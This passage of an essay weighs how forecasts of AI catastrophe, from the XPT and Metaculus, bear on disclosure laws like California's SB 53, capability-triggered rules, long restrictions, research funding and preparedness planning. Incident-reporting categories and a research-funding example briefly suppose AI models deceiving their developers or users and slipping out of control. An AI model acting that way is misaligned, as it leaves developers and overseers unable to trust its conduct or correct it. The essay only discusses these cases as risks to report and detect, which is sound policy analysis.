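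Another reply is that people can criticise and revise a stated number more easily than a vague phrase. Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus at the time, makes this argument in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are incoherent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the overall risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The error supports Hickman's argument, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

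Hickman also points to forecasts of the war in Ukraine. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

The example shows that a running estimate can be very useful when evidence keeps arriving. Evidence about extinction is much scarcer, and few people changed their minds during the XPT. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the estimates could now converge for a bad reason. The XPT's medians are public, so participants in a future tournament who earn money by predicting each other's estimates could start from those medians.

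Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts. People at congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but they rarely say how large they think it is. With published estimates, a participant can say she is more or less worried than the experts and explain what they missed. Karger compares such estimates to surveys of professional forecasters' expectations for inflation and growth, which go back to the 1960s.

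The comparison works for measuring opinion but not for correcting it, because economists learn within months what inflation was and so know how far to trust the survey. Karger himself recognises that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers online, and easier to rely on an analyst who explains how something might happen. So the published estimates can help officials find out what they disagree about, but can't be the public reason for a restriction.

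Another reply is that wide disagreement is useful information. If well-informed people give answers from nearly zero to 12%, a government knows not to plan as if the risk were certainly tiny or certainly large. Disagreement alone doesn't show that it should choose cheap or reversible measures, though people often conclude this. Suppose half of a panel says 0.01% and the other half says 10%. A government that trusts both halves equally should act on about 5%, which could justify very expensive measures. Reversible measures are attractive when the government expects to learn more later and can still act then.

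A reader's comment strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, forecasters might put the probability of disaster close to zero only because they expected governments to try to deflect it. They can avoid this problem for asteroids by estimating the risk if nobody acts, but it isn't clear what "nobody acts" means for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. A single probability of extinction is therefore a poor guide to policy, even if it is accurate, unless the forecaster says what she assumes people will do.

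Together, the replies support publishing estimates and using them in debate. They don't overcome the objection to restricting people's freedom mainly because of a median estimate, but most AI policies don't depend on such an estimate.

### What each policy needs

Every policy needs forecasts to have value in the end, but policies differ in what would make a forecast useless to them.

| Policy | Example | What it needs most from forecasts | Does it matter whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 3%? |
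|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | California's SB 53 | Consistency | Hardly |
| Rules triggered by capabilities | The EU's code of practice | Quality over the next few years | A little |
| Costly or irreversible restrictions | A ban on downloadable models | Quality over decades, and good estimates of the ban's effects | Often |
| Research funding | Britain's AI Security Institute | Good estimates of what each project would change | For the total budget, but not for choosing between projects on the same risk |

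### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains its main duties, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

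The text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below extinction. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is impossible can still want to know about such incidents. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks provide at least a rough reference class for events of that size.

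People with opposite long-run forecasts support such laws. The Knight Institute essay lists incident reporting and whistleblower protections among measures that would help whatever happens with AI. Kapoor also worked with people from the *AI 2027* side of the debate on *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which found that the two sides largely agreed on policy priorities for the near future.

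Complying with these laws also takes little work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a US reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. The paper estimates that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

But a cheap law may also achieve little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law doesn't require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they find in a model they have already released. The law also provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Disclosure prevents harm only if customers, courts or officials act on the information.

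Incident reports also give forecasters outcomes to score their predictions against. The incidents listed in Mayer Brown (2025) include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators also narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. That will leave out near misses, which usually happen far more often than disasters and would build up a record faster.

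The EU has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that a narrow reading of the EU's reporting duty could leave serious events unreported. It cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and two others from May and June 2026.

### Rules triggered by capabilities

Some rules take effect only once a test shows that AI can do a particular thing, such as help a novice make a virus. Governments and companies use forecasts to decide when to start preparing.

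Suppose a rule applies once AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person five working days, and the best models can now do tasks that take one. The length of task they can do has to double about 2.3 times before the rule applies. That leaves about 16 months to prepare if each doubling takes seven months, but eight if each takes three and a half. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready four months early in the first case and four months late in the second. The calculation is the same whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.38% or 3%.

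The EU's code already calls for such forecasts, and companies have begun to write them into their policies. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a company document that METR hosts, covers four kinds of risk, including loss of control and cyberattacks. It sets tiers of model capability, describes the safeguards for each and estimates when the company may reach higher ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the code also relies on risk estimates because companies must set their limits in advance.

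Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind because milestones arrive often enough for forecasters to build a record, and because preparing for economic disruption, for example, restricts people's freedom very little. But they worry about choosing the wrong milestone. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they thought meant little for policy.

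The trigger can also go out of date. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend letting an agency update such definitions, since legislators would have to pass a new law each time.

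### Restrictions that are hard to undo

Long-run estimates of the risk matter most for policies such as a long pause in AI development or a permanent ban on downloadable models. If a restriction is justified only when the risk of extinction is above 1%, the XPT's median expert and median superforecaster should disagree about it. The experts should also disagree with each other, since a quarter of them answered 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here, because nobody has a track record on such questions that could settle the disagreement.

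*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) argues that a government should need a stronger justification for a measure that responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The paper considers US export controls on advanced chips modest by this standard, though in its view they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading for only a few months.

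They also draw a warning from the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A forecast that counted only the crimes would have left out most of what was at stake.

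Waiting for proof has an equally serious problem. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", a demand that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites and criticizes. But convincing evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe may arrive only with the catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

Governments can rely less on long-run risk estimates by making restrictions shorter. A law could delay a model's release for three months while outsiders test it, then expire unless legislators renew it. If the risk turns out to be tiny, the public has lost three months' use of one model. If the testers find something alarming, the government has evidence it can explain to the public before the company publishes a model that nobody can withdraw.

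### Research funding

Someone who funds research needs to know how much each project would reduce the risk. Let $p$ be the probability of a catastrophe and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the shares of it that two equally expensive projects would remove. Project A is better than project B if

$$p\,r_A > p\,r_B$$

and $p$ cancels out. If one project would remove 0.2% of the risk and the other 0.1%, the first is twice as good whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. The size of the risk matters when the funder sets the total budget or compares AI with other dangers. It doesn't help her choose between two projects that address the same danger.

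Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 that tournaments reward people for judging ways to reduce risks, as well as for predicting disasters. They suggested using reciprocal scoring to find which measures strong forecasters think would help most, though teams can agree and still be wrong. A funder could check part of the answer by asking for forecasts of results due within a year or two, such as whether a new method will detect a model that deceives its users. The funder would still have to judge how much detecting such models would reduce the larger risk.

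Research funding also makes sense for people who distrust all the estimates. The Knight Institute essay recommends more research on how criminals actually use AI and more joint projects between people with opposing views. Both could reduce the uncertainty that makes costly restrictions hard to justify.

### When honesty matters most

A user who can check a forecaster's accuracy has some protection against dishonesty. For example, anyone who knew about The Weather Channel's wet bias could read its "20%" as "about 5%" and plan accordingly, without learning why the published figure was too high.

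Nobody can correct forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, because there is no track record. If the forecaster also has a stake in the answer, the user depends almost entirely on her honesty. California depends on a company in this way when the company reports the risks from its unreleased models. The company knows more than the state, it gains from appearing safe, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether its assessment was right.

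SB 53 makes something close to consistency a legal duty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can therefore tell the public that the risk is low, and turn out to be wrong, if it sincerely and reasonably believes this, but not if it believes the risk is high.

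A company can still say nothing. A reader of *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* predicted that the rule would encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The required reports limit this, but they don't have to include any probabilities. A regulator could ask every company the same few questions on the same date each year, such as the chance that one of its models will cause a billion dollars of damage within 12 months. It would then be easy to notice when a company didn't answer, and some of the answers could eventually be scored.

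SB 53 also makes dishonesty a little easier to prove, because companies that black out parts of a published document must keep the full version for five years. Employees could provide better evidence, but Winter and Bullock note that the law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer who overhears that the published figure is false may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a breach of the law.

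### Planning for a range of dates

A government that can't tell when AI will become dangerous could plan for the date in the most credible forecast, or it could prepare for a wide range of dates. Winter and Bullock favour a version of the second approach, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but hire experts, test models, collect reports and improve security at AI companies, so that they could act competently if the danger became clear. These preparations take years, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

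A made-up example shows the benefits and costs of such a plan. Suppose dangerous AI arrives either before or after 2030, and would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country. A crash programme costs 40 and prevents all the damage. A slow programme costs 10 but isn't ready until 2030. A mixed plan costs 20, would halve the damage from an arrival before 2030, and is fully ready by then.

| Plan | Total cost if AI arrives early | Total cost if AI arrives late |
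|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 40 | 40 |
| Slow programme | 110 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 70 | 20 |

The mixed plan is never the cheapest in hindsight, costing 30 more than the crash programme if AI arrives early and 10 more than the slow programme if it arrives late. But it is the cheapest on average if the chance of an early arrival is between 20% and 40%. A government that uses it therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance is 25% or 35%, but does need to know that it isn't 5% or 70%.

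Winter and Bullock accept that their strategy also rests on predictions, in particular that there is a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. They conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparing. That goes too far for a strategy meant to rely less on uncertain forecasts. Someone who thinks such a transformation is very unlikely would still want a few good inspectors, but wouldn't support almost unlimited spending.

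A government that builds up the power to regulate AI may also use it too soon or for the wrong purposes. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They point to a dispute in which they think the US government punished Anthropic by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They want elected bodies to oversee the agencies instead. Oversight makes abuse less likely but slows the agencies down, which could matter a great deal if AI arrives at the early end of the range.
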